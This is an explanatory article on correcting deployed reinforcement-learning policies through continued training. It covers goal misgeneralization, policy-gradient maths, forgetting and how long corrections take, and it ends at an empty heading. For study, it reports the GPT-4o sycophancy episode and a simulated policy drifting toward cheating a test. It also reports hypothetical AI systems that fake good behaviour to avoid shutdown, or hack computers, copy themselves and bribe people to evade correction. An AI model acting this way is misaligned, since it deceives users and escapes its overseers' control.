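# Correcting a deployed reinforcement-learning policy by continued training: speed, relapse and forgetting

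## What does it mean to correct a policy after deployment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program, or agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one level of a video game or one conversation with a chatbot user, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim of training as finding a policy with the highest possible expected return.

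Developers usually train a policy in a simulator, against copies of itself or on recorded examples, then freeze its weights and deploy it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue against this practice in *Position* and call it "train-then-fix". Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. When conditions drift away from those of training, a frozen policy gets worse until engineers retrain it, so over a long deployment its performance repeatedly falls and recovers. Freezing does no harm when nothing remains to learn, as with one checkers program that has provably solved its game.

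Online correction means leaving the training algorithm running after deployment. The algorithm keeps updating the policy from its live experience, and these updates are supposed to remove the failure.

### Failures of skill and failures of goal

Policies fail in different ways, as the video game CoinRun illustrates. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it from the pixels on the screen. The agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so a policy that ran right earned exactly as much reward as one that looked for coins.

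The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Here the agent pursued the proxy goal "run right", which coincided with the intended goal throughout training. Langosco and colleagues instead count it as a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck on the way.

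A deployed policy that keeps its skills can do worse than one that loses them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed and accumulated negative reward, though standing still would have scored about zero. It kept following even though it received its past reward as an input. A frozen policy need not change its behaviour in response to such an input, whereas continued training uses the reward to update the weights.

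The distinction gives some hope that failures like CoinRun's are quick to correct. A policy that cannot jump has to learn to jump, while the CoinRun policy can already reach most places in a level and only has to head for a different one. Shah and colleagues nearly make quick correction part of their definition. They require that the policy be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, and they provisionally define "capable" as quickly tunable, compared with learning from scratch. This excludes any failure that takes very long to train away, so the definition is not evidence that failures like CoinRun's are quick to correct, which only experiments can show.

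A second reason to think that continued training might help is that the reward in CoinRun was correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, distinguish this case from specification gaming, where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward. More training on a badly chosen reward would only strengthen the fault.

### One update, step by step

The updates in question are policy-gradient updates, which change the weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more probable. They rest on one formula:

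$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with those weights gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, at step $t$ of the episode. $J(\theta)$ is the expected return. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast a quantity rises as that weight rises. $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over episodes that this same policy produces. In words, the gradient of the expected return is the average of the return times the gradient of the log-probability of the action. (Most implementations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward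 of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.)

The logarithm in the policy-gradient formula lets the learner estimate the gradient from live experience. Expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return. Differentiating it produces gradients of probabilities, and the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the sum back into an average, which the learner can estimate by running the policy. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. The learner therefore needs no model of the environment, only a record of what the policy did and what reward followed.

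Suppose that the developers deploy the CoinRun policy in levels where the coin can lie anywhere, and leave the updates on. The policy plays a batch of $M$ episodes while the system records every situation, action and reward. For each action the system then adds up the reward that came afterwards: 10 if the agent went on to touch the coin, 0 if it did not. From these numbers it estimates the gradient and moves the weights:

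$$\hat g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_t G_t^{(i)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat g$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. The new weights replace the old ones in the live system, and the cycle repeats with fresh episodes. The gradient estimate is right on average, but as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, the estimate from any one batch can differ from the true gradient. Some updates therefore move the weights in the wrong direction.

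The episodes have to be fresh because the formula averages over the current policy's own behaviour, which makes the training on-policy. According to OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a course on reinforcement learning, the training objective is no longer connected to actual performance after the first step on a batch, and performance usually collapses if one keeps optimizing on that batch. The speed of correction therefore depends on how quickly the policy can be redeployed to collect new episodes. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab, a code-completion product that learns from its users in this way, needs one and a half to two hours for each round of deployment and data collection.

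Under the formula as written, an episode in which the agent misses the coin produces no update, because the return is 0 and so is the product. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the return, usually the return that a second network, the critic, predicts from that situation. If the critic predicts 10 and the agent gets 0, the update makes the actions it took less probable. Murphy shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make the estimate less noisy. The agent therefore still learns from the contrast between episodes that reach the coin and episodes that do not, so it has to reach some coins, if only by accident, before the updates can favour doing so.

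Suppose the policy makes a single decision, whether to turn back for a coin behind it. It turns back with probability $p$, which one weight sets through the logistic function, and earns 10 if it does and 0 if it does not. The expected gradient is then $10\,p(1-p)$, which is 2.5 when $p$ is one half and about 0.1 when $p$ is one in a hundred. A policy that almost never takes the right action therefore changes slowly at first.

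The agent in CoinRun trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which takes many gradient steps on each batch instead of one. PPO limits how far these steps change the policy by clipping the objective. Once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value when the batch was collected, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective.

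### Other remedies for a failing policy

Developers can sometimes correct a deployed policy with simpler repairs that involve no new training. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, late on the Sunday after the release. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

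| Remedy | What changes | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued updates | The weights, in small steps, on live experience | A trustworthy reward after deployment | Other abilities may suffer; failures go on during learning |
| Rolling back | The weights return to an earlier version | An earlier version without the fault | Loses the newer version's gains |
| Retraining offline | The weights, on data gathered beforehand | A way to reproduce the failure in training | The old policy goes on failing until the new one is ready |
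| Changing instructions or memory | The text that the model works from | A policy that takes instructions | A fix for one task can disturb another |
| Handing over to a person | Who makes the decision | Staff, and a way to spot the failure | Costs labour; the policy does not improve |

Not every remedy works for every policy. Rolling back the CoinRun agent would not help, because no earlier version went for coins in the new positions. Rewriting its instructions is not possible either, because the network takes only pixels as input.

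For language models, changing the memory is a serious alternative to changing the weights. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), weight updates need training infrastructure, risk forgetting, and require new evaluation and safety checks each time. Its method instead stores short written lessons from past episodes and retrieves them when relevant. On the stronger of two models, stored corrections raised the agent's task pass rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Stored lessons are also easy to delete, so *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping recent facts and preferences in memory and reserving weight updates for stable patterns, with regression tests (checks that old abilities still work) around each update.

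An agent can lose old abilities even when its weights are frozen. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a rule learned from one kind of program repair may later enter the prompts for unrelated tasks through a shared memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measured such a loss in an open language model with 8 billion parameters, which worked through tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. A method that only rewrote the prompt improved the financial answers by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain after moving on to biology. When facts changed between stages, online reinforcement learning adapted best of the approaches compared, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards.

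### What continued updating requires

Correcting a policy after deployment mainly requires someone or something to keep scoring its actions correctly, because a policy gradient multiplies every change by a reward. Behdin and colleagues call the suitable setting measurable deployment, in which the agent's limited capacity and resources keep it from starting with a perfect policy, but a reward signal that people can trust remains available while it works. Ride-hailing platforms record completed rides and coding assistants record accepted suggestions, so both may qualify. A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case because instruments can score everything it does in the factory, but feedback in a home comes only occasionally and a worn sensor can corrupt it. Behdin and colleagues also argue that policies in measurable deployment should never stop learning, though a single correction doesn't require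 this.

Plentiful feedback isn't necessarily trustworthy. The flattering version of GPT-4o was trained with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This training took place before release, so the episode doesn't test online correction, but it does show that training on a plausible live signal can encourage flattery.

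Continued training also cannot undo permanent damage that the agent does to its environment while learning. Shah and colleagues ran an agent that learned continuously in a small simulated world, where it earned reward by felling trees and new trees appeared faster when more were standing. In runs where no trees could appear once the last one was gone, the agent felled them all, and no later update could have restored the reward. Behdin and colleagues accordingly advise operators to monitor performance and safety constraints while the policy learns, and to keep a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly.

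### Forgetting, relapse and annealing

Catastrophic forgetting is the severe loss of earlier abilities through training on new data alone. It can happen because one set of weights serves every situation, so an update made for one situation also alters behaviour in others, which is called interference. If the new CoinRun levels happened to contain no enemies, nothing in the updates would preserve the skill of dodging them. PPO's clipping offers limited protection because it is applied relative to the policy that collected the latest batch, not the one originally deployed, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Researchers often measure the loss as backward transfer, which is negative when forgetting has occurred. It is the score on each earlier task at the end of all training minus the score just after training on that task, averaged over the earlier tasks.

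Relapse is the return of a corrected failure while training continues. For example, a CoinRun policy relapses if it learns to fetch coins wherever they lie, then some updates later runs past them to the wall again. The policy loses the correction itself, but may recover it after a few more updates.

Annealing means lowering the step size $\alpha$ over time, often towards zero. A large step can remove a failure in fewer updates, but it also carries more of each batch's noise into the weights, so a common compromise is to start large and finish small. Behdin and colleagues point out that once the step size reaches zero, the agent follows one fixed policy from then on, even if the deployment keeps producing reward data.

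## Can continued updates correct a policy that pursues the wrong goal?

Continued updates can in principle correct a policy that pursues the wrong goal, because that goal can earn less reward than the right one after deployment even if both earned the same in training. In the original CoinRun levels, running right and fetching the coin both earned 10. Once the coin can lie anywhere, an agent that runs past it earns nothing. The correction can still fail, for instance if the agent almost never tries the right action, or if one mistake does damage that no later update can repair.

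### Why the gradient favours the intended goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training on such a level never counts against a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended one, so training there can count against it.

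A small extension of the earlier one-weight example shows what this does to the gradient. The weight $w$ now sets the probability $p$ that the policy heads for the coin at the start of a level instead of running right. In a share $\beta$ of the levels the coin lies off the path of an agent that runs right. Heading for the coin always earns 10, while running right earns 10 in the other levels and 0 in these. The expected return and its gradient are then

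$$J = 10\,(1-\beta+\beta p), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dw} = 10\,\beta\,p\,(1-p).$$

In the original training $\beta$ was 0, so the gradient was 0 whatever the value of $p$, and millions more updates on the same levels would not have moved the policy towards the coin on average. When $\beta$ is above 0, the gradient is positive and the average update makes heading for the coin more probable. The correction stalls if any factor is close to zero. The factor of 10 is present only if the deployed system still receives the reward, $\beta$ is small if the coin usually lies on the agent's path, and $p$ is small if the agent hardly ever heads for the coin.

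Placing coins at random leaves $\beta$ well below 1, because an agent that runs right hits many of them by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CoinRun* with a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels with random placement, so the reward still reinforces the proxy goal in more than half of the levels.

### The nearest experiments

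A direct test would keep training the CoinRun agent with PPO on the true reward, in levels with randomly placed coins, and record how often it still ran past the coin. Several experiments come close, but each changes part of this setup, so their evidence is indirect.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents for 3 million steps to reach one object, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes, then for another 3 million steps to reach an object of a different colour or shape. Reward often dropped at the switch and then recovered rapidly, as one would expect if the agents kept their ability to navigate and only had to learn a new destination.

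The old goal did not disappear, however. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes that held two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Agents still favoured the colour or shape of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal had neither. To explain such preferences, the researchers fitted a model with ten adjustable numbers, $w$, which set how much an agent values each object. If a maze holds the rewarded object $g$ and another object $d$, training changes these numbers roughly as follows, leaving out a factor that stops the choices from becoming completely certain:

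$$\Delta w \;\propto\; \Pi_g\,\big[(1-\Pi_g)\,u_g - \Pi_d\,u_d\big]$$

$\Pi_g$ and $\Pi_d$ are the probabilities that the agent goes for each object, and $u_g$ and $u_d$ are the changes to $w$ that raise each object's value. The second term lowers the value of $d$ in proportion to how often the agent goes for it. If $d$ is absent, this term is zero, and the update does not directly lower the value of $d$.

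In the runs where the old goal persisted, the mazes held only the rewarded object, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing the old goal. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle still has a right-hand end, so an agent that goes there loses reward and the updates can weaken the habit. By the same reasoning, a correction may leave the proxy goal intact wherever live experience does not contradict it. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and tested only one kind of maze, though the pattern held across many pairs of goals. Their model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut choices, against 77.28% for a version that ignored everything before the last stage.

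In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) continued training in the same mazes but changed the reward. Their agent was a mouse that earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a region in the upper right corner of the maze. When that region is small, such agents learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The researchers paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of these runs, and they trained a reward model on its preferences. They then resumed PPO training on the original mazes with this reward.

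For seven region sizes, the agent afterwards did better on randomly placed cheese than an agent trained on the game's own reward throughout. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because the two goals never conflicted during the resumed training and so a better reward could not help.

Armstrong and colleagues continued training their agent in levels where the proxy goal fails, but without the game's reward. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and stored images from the first 50 steps of each. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person chose between them by picking one of two images, and the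 agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function. A "prudent" version had no human help and maximized the average of the two reward functions.

| Agent | Source of information in the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Both estimated rewards, averaged | 65.42% |
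| ACE agent | One estimated reward, chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the always-right program by only 3.63 percentage points, possibly because it dodged enemies better. The ACE agent beat it by 16.20 points. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the standard agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind the agent, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin.

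These results suggest that further training on a roughly correct reward can redirect a CoinRun policy, but the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The researchers did not train a comparison agent on the wrong reward for the same 100,000 steps, so some of the gain could come from practice in the new levels.

### What the updates need

Correcting the policy may require enough training situations in which the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behavior. The best evidence comes from agents trained from scratch on a mixture of levels. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents ran past the coin far less often when 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins, and that higher shares helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to fetch coins from anywhere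 in it.

Other games needed a larger share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. In three grid-based mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001% to 10%. PPO agents kept the proxy goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. A small share may not be enough because it limits how much the proxy goal can lower the average return. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a policy fails completely in a share $\alpha$ of levels, its average return falls by at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore leave the proxy goal in place whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

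A deployed system that fails in one conversation out of a thousand has the same problem, because the failure hardly changes its average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by having the training program choose levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. That is easier in a simulator than in live use, where customers decide which situations arise.

These percentages are thresholds for preventing a wrong goal, and correcting one could take a larger or smaller share. A deployed policy already has the skills it needs, which should make correction easier. But Brown and Young found that when two successive goals shared a colour or shape, agents learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. An old goal that still earns some reward may slow learning of a new one in the same way.

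**The reward needs to be reliable in distinguishing levels.** Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but warn that real reward functions may be wrong in these corner cases. The reward need not be complete. When Nait El Barj and Sautory's reward model clearly preferred one run, it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo at least 95% of the time on a separate set of comparisons, but it detected only about half of GPT-4 Turbo's clear preferences. Training on it still improved the agent. Omissions of this kind do less harm than a reward that consistently favours something users do not want.

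To correct a policy, continued updates need some attempts at the right action. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right reaches many coins by accident, but this teaches it little about turning back. PPO usually includes a small bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which produces occasional detours. These become useful once the agent can connect the reward with the sight of the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied a PPO agent in CoinRun and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the updates have to teach the network to notice coins as well as to approach them, which would lengthen the correction.

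The critic is another obstacle. Langosco and colleagues showed their critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. It predicted much more reward near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In their settings, PPO scores an action mostly by the rewards and the critic's predictions over the next few dozen steps. An agent that turns back for a distant coin moves away from where the critic predicts reward, so early updates may discourage turning back until the critic has learned that reaching the wall at the end of the level no longer brings reward.

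A supervisor could supply the missing attempts. Trinh and Nguyen let their agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But when methods used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. An on-policy update also can't directly use the supervisor's actions, so the agent would have to learn from them another way, such as by imitation.

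### Failures that no update can undo

The most serious objection to relying on online correction is that the update comes only after the agent has acted. Shah and colleagues treat an agent that never stops learning like any other, with its past experience at every moment as the training set and its next action as a test. A goal that fitted all past rewards can still be the wrong one for the next situation. If that one action does permanent damage, later updates cannot repair it, however well they correct the policy.

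Their Tree Gridworld, the tree-felling world mentioned earlier, shows both a successful correction and its limit. It is a 10-by-10 grid with at most ten trees. While $n$ trees stand, a new one appears with probability

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

Trees regrow at a rate of about 0.29 with nine standing and about 0.09 with one, but only one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop less when few trees remain.

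The agent started with random moves and rarely felled a tree, so the grid stayed almost full. At that stage, felling as fast as possible and felling sustainably required the same improvement, and every gain in skill raised the reward. Once it was skilled, the agent kept felling when only one to three trees were left, and most of the 256 copies of the world it was learning in lost all their trees. The reward then stayed near zero for a long time. As the updates continued, the agent learned to leave the last three trees alone, and the trees and the reward then recovered. By the end it mostly left trees alone unless at least seven were standing, and there were usually six to nine. Runs with other random seeds went the same way.

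This experiment is the most direct case among these of continued updates correcting a wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, and the policy moved from the proxy goal to the intended one without anyone intervening. The agent was trained with V-MPO rather than PPO, but both methods learn on-policy. Unlike in a typical deployment, the agent itself caused the change in conditions.

The set-up also helped the policy recover. Some of the 256 grids kept their trees, and all 256 trained one shared policy. Even if every grid had been bare, a new tree would have appeared in one of them about every 4,000 steps, whereas an agent training on one grid would have waited a million steps on average. The runs described earlier, in which a bare grid stayed bare, never recovered.

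Most failures are recoverable, like missing a coin in a game, rather than irreversible, like cutting down a forest. The next level starts afresh, or a programmer rejects a bad code suggestion, and the system has another chance to learn. A frozen policy with the same wrong goal would make the same irreversible mistake and would also keep making the recoverable ones. This is a good argument for updating a policy that is already in use and whose failures people can put right.

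The Tree Gridworld example does not show that updating a policy is always at least as safe as freezing it. Freezing the early policy would have preserved the forest, because the agent was still too unskilled to destroy it. Further updates gave the agent that skill before they taught it to stop destroying the forest.

The objection is strongest where even one failure is too many. Suppose a policy fails in one episode out of a thousand and the updates need a thousand episodes to correct it. On average it fails once before it is corrected, which matters less if the failure is recoverable, but if failures are irreversible, the chance of at least one is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Faster learning lowers this chance but cannot bring it to zero if the updates have to learn from the failure itself. Preventing such failures requires safeguards that act beforehand, such as tests in a simulator,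 limits on what the agent can do or a person's approval.

An agent could also escape correction by stopping the updates. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose goal is for people to press the "merge" button on its work. It writes useful code while that is the best way to get approval, then hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself there and steals money to bribe people into pressing the button. No training process would reach those copies. Another of their hypothetical systems behaves exactly as intended during training to avoid being shut down by its developers. It therefore earns full reward and the gradient provides no correction, as in CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end.

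Shah and colleagues find the details of the coding story implausible, but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Experiments with the CoinRun, maze and tree agents could not have tested this, because none of the agents' actions could affect the program that was training them.

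## How many updates does a correction take?

The longer a correction takes, the more often the policy fails along the way. The number of updates depends mainly on how often the deployed policy already does the right thing. In a model simple enough to solve by hand, a policy that picks the intended goal one time in ten needs about 130 updates to pick it half the time, while one that picks it one time in a thousand needs about 10,000.

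### A model with two choices

The one-weight policy from the earlier CoinRun examples also gives a time for the correction. Write its weight as $\theta$, so that it picks the intended goal with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let $\Delta$ be the extra reward that this goal earns on average over the proxy goal. If $t$ counts updates and each one is small, the weight moves as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \alpha\Delta\,p(1-p) = \frac{\alpha\Delta}{2+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}.$$

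Collecting the terms in $\theta$ on one side and integrating gives the number of updates from a starting weight $\theta_0$ to a later weight $\theta_1$:

$$t = \frac{G(\theta_1)-G(\theta_0)}{\alpha\Delta}, \qquad G(\theta) = e^{\theta}-e^{-\theta}+2\theta.$$

With $\alpha\Delta = 0.1$, for instance a step size of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the formula gives these times:

| Starting probability of the intended goal | Updates to reach 10% | Updates to reach 50% | Updates to reach 90% |
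|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 133 | 266 |
| 1% | 949 | 1,082 | 1,215 |
| 0.1% | 9,995 | 10,128 | 10,261 |

Most of the updates occur on a plateau where $p$ barely rises. A policy that starts at 1% takes 949 updates to reach 10%, then another 266 to reach 90%. At 50%, one update adds about 0.6 percentage points to $p$, roughly 640 times what it adds at 1%.

The plateau is so long because a small $p$ slows learning in two ways. The policy seldom tries the intended goal, so that choice is seldom reinforced. A given change in $\theta$ also moves $p$ very little when $p$ is close to zero. Together, these effects make $p$ grow by about $\alpha\Delta p^2$ per update, so $1/p$ falls by about $\alpha\Delta$ per update. For a policy at 1%, $1/p$ starts at 100 and falls by 0.1 per update, so the correction takes about 1,000 updates. A policy that starts with a tenth of that probability needs about ten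 times as many.

The end of the correction is as slow as the beginning, because the formula is symmetric about 50%. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 949 updates, and from 99% to 99.9% another 9,046. Late in the correction, the policy still picks the proxy goal in roughly a fraction $1/(\alpha\Delta t)$ of episodes, so rare failures continue long after the policy looks fixed. Over the 2,164 updates from 1% to 99%, it picks the proxy goal half the time on average. If each update uses 100 episodes, that is about 108,000 failures.

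The reward gap matters as much as the step size. If the two goals conflict in only one episode out of a thousand, the average gap shrinks a thousandfold and every correction time in the table grows by the same factor. Waiting for data can add to the delay. Cursor Tab takes one and a half to two hours per round, and at that pace 1,082 updates would take 68 to 90 days if each round produced one update.

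These figures show how correction time scales, but they don't predict it for a real policy, which has millions of weights and makes many decisions per episode. Brown and Young fitted a ten-number model to their maze agents, which suggests that a few numbers can describe a real agent's goals, but they did not use the model to predict how many updates a change of goal would take.

### What sampling noise adds

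The formula describes the average update, and individual batches can differ from it. With one episode per update and a start at 1%, the number of updates needed to reach 50% has a standard deviation across runs of about 230, a fifth of the average. With 100 episodes per update and the same $\alpha\Delta$, the standard deviation falls to about 23.

Noise matters more when attempts are very rare. If the probability $p$ of attempting the intended goal is 0.1%, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no attempt. All the episodes in such a batch earn the same reward, so the weights don't change. The first attempt takes $1/p$ episodes on average, here 1,000, and a larger step size cannot shorten that wait.

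Chance can also determine which of several behaviours a policy learns. The research group Geodesic simulated a policy with three possible actions, two of which earned the same high reward. Each update changes an action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the policy's current average. The two good actions have the same advantage, so the more probable one gets the larger update and its lead grows, an effect Geodesic calls "rich-get-richer". When the two started with equal probability, random sampling in the first few updates determined which one the policy came to favour. Outcomes varied more with small batches and large steps.

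This feedback can entrench a proxy goal before deployment. While a CoinRun agent is still unskilled, running right and fetching the coin both earn more than falling into a pit, and on the original levels they earn the same reward. If running right starts out more probable, its lead grows as the agent improves, although it never earns more than fetching the coin. The policy may then be deployed with a very small $p$, at the far end of the plateau.

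Geodesic also tried unequal rewards. An honest way of doing a task worked 80% of the time, and a way of cheating the test always worked. When cheating started out rare, the policy learned the honest way first and kept to it for a while, then shifted towards cheating with further updates. The same reasoning applies when the higher-reward action is the one users want. In CoinRun, a program that always runs right gets about 55% of randomly placed coins. Running right therefore earns a fairly high reward, and the policy may keep doing so for a long time before it changes. An operator who took a flat reward curve as a sign that training had finished could stop too early. Geodesic presents these simulations as a source of intuition, not as proof about language models.

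### Behaviour that never occurs cannot spread

Evolutionary biologists describe the spread of a trait with the Price equation, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning in language models. Let $s$ score how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $T$ be the average score over the answers that the policy gives. Let $\omega$ be the probability of an answer after an update divided by its probability before. Then the change in the trait is

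$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance measures selection, and it is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer itself, because a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

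In the two-choice model the trait is picking the intended goal, so $T = p$. The covariance is then the variance of the trait, $p(1-p)$, times the difference that the update makes between the two choices, which is about $\alpha\Delta\,p(1-p)$. Their product is $\alpha\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$, the slow growth found above. Selection cannot change a trait that a policy always or never shows, because the trait doesn't vary. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with 512 prompts, 16 possible answers to each, and a reward that depended only on answer quality. A trait that was positively correlated with quality increased, one that was negatively correlated decreased, and one that no answer displayed could not change.

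A neural network is less strict than this simulation, because it normally gives every answer at least a tiny probability and an update made for one answer also shifts similar ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a formula for this in language models, in which every sampled answer can raise or lower the probability of any other by an amount that depends on a coupling between the two. A behaviour absent from a batch can therefore become more likely when related answers are sampled. But this gain is still multiplied by the behaviour's current probability, so a rare behaviour grows slowly.

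Soubki and colleagues also measured how fast a behaviour can spread when the model does produce it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open language model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. Each run had 100 updates of 128 answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The Price equation, applied from one update to the next, closely accounted for the measured change. So 12,800 answers were enough to make a habit nearly universal, although this was a bad habit that the reward never targeted. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition with co-authors from three other organisations.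 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) uses it to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Plateaus and sudden drops in a gridworld

A plateau followed by a quick switch also appears in agents with full neural networks. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, using the plain policy gradient without a baseline. They measured its regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return it got. In the run they describe most fully, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the others.

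The mouse first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese wherever the cheese was. Regret stayed roughly constant during each stage and dropped suddenly at each change. Going to the top-left is a proxy goal much like running right in CoinRun, so the last change resembles an online correction, except that this agent started untrained and its mixture of levels never changed.

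Elliott and colleagues explain the plateaus differently from the two-choice model. In their theory a learner prefers simple policies until it has seen enough episodes to justify a more complicated one. For a simple policy and a better but more complex one, the switch comes after $n^*$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

Here $\delta G$ is the difference in regret and $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient. With a complexity difference of 10, the switch comes after about 650 episodes if the regret difference is 0.1, and after about 9,100 if it is 0.01.

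Both accounts predict that a small reward gap delays the correction, but they imply different remedies. If rare attempts cause the plateau, more exploration should shorten it. If the intended policy is harder to represent, increasing the share of levels in which the simple policy fails may help more than increasing attempts alone. In the experiments, estimated complexity jumped when regret fell, as the theory predicts. The theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, and how closely ordinary gradient training follows it is an open question.

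### When the network does not register the coin

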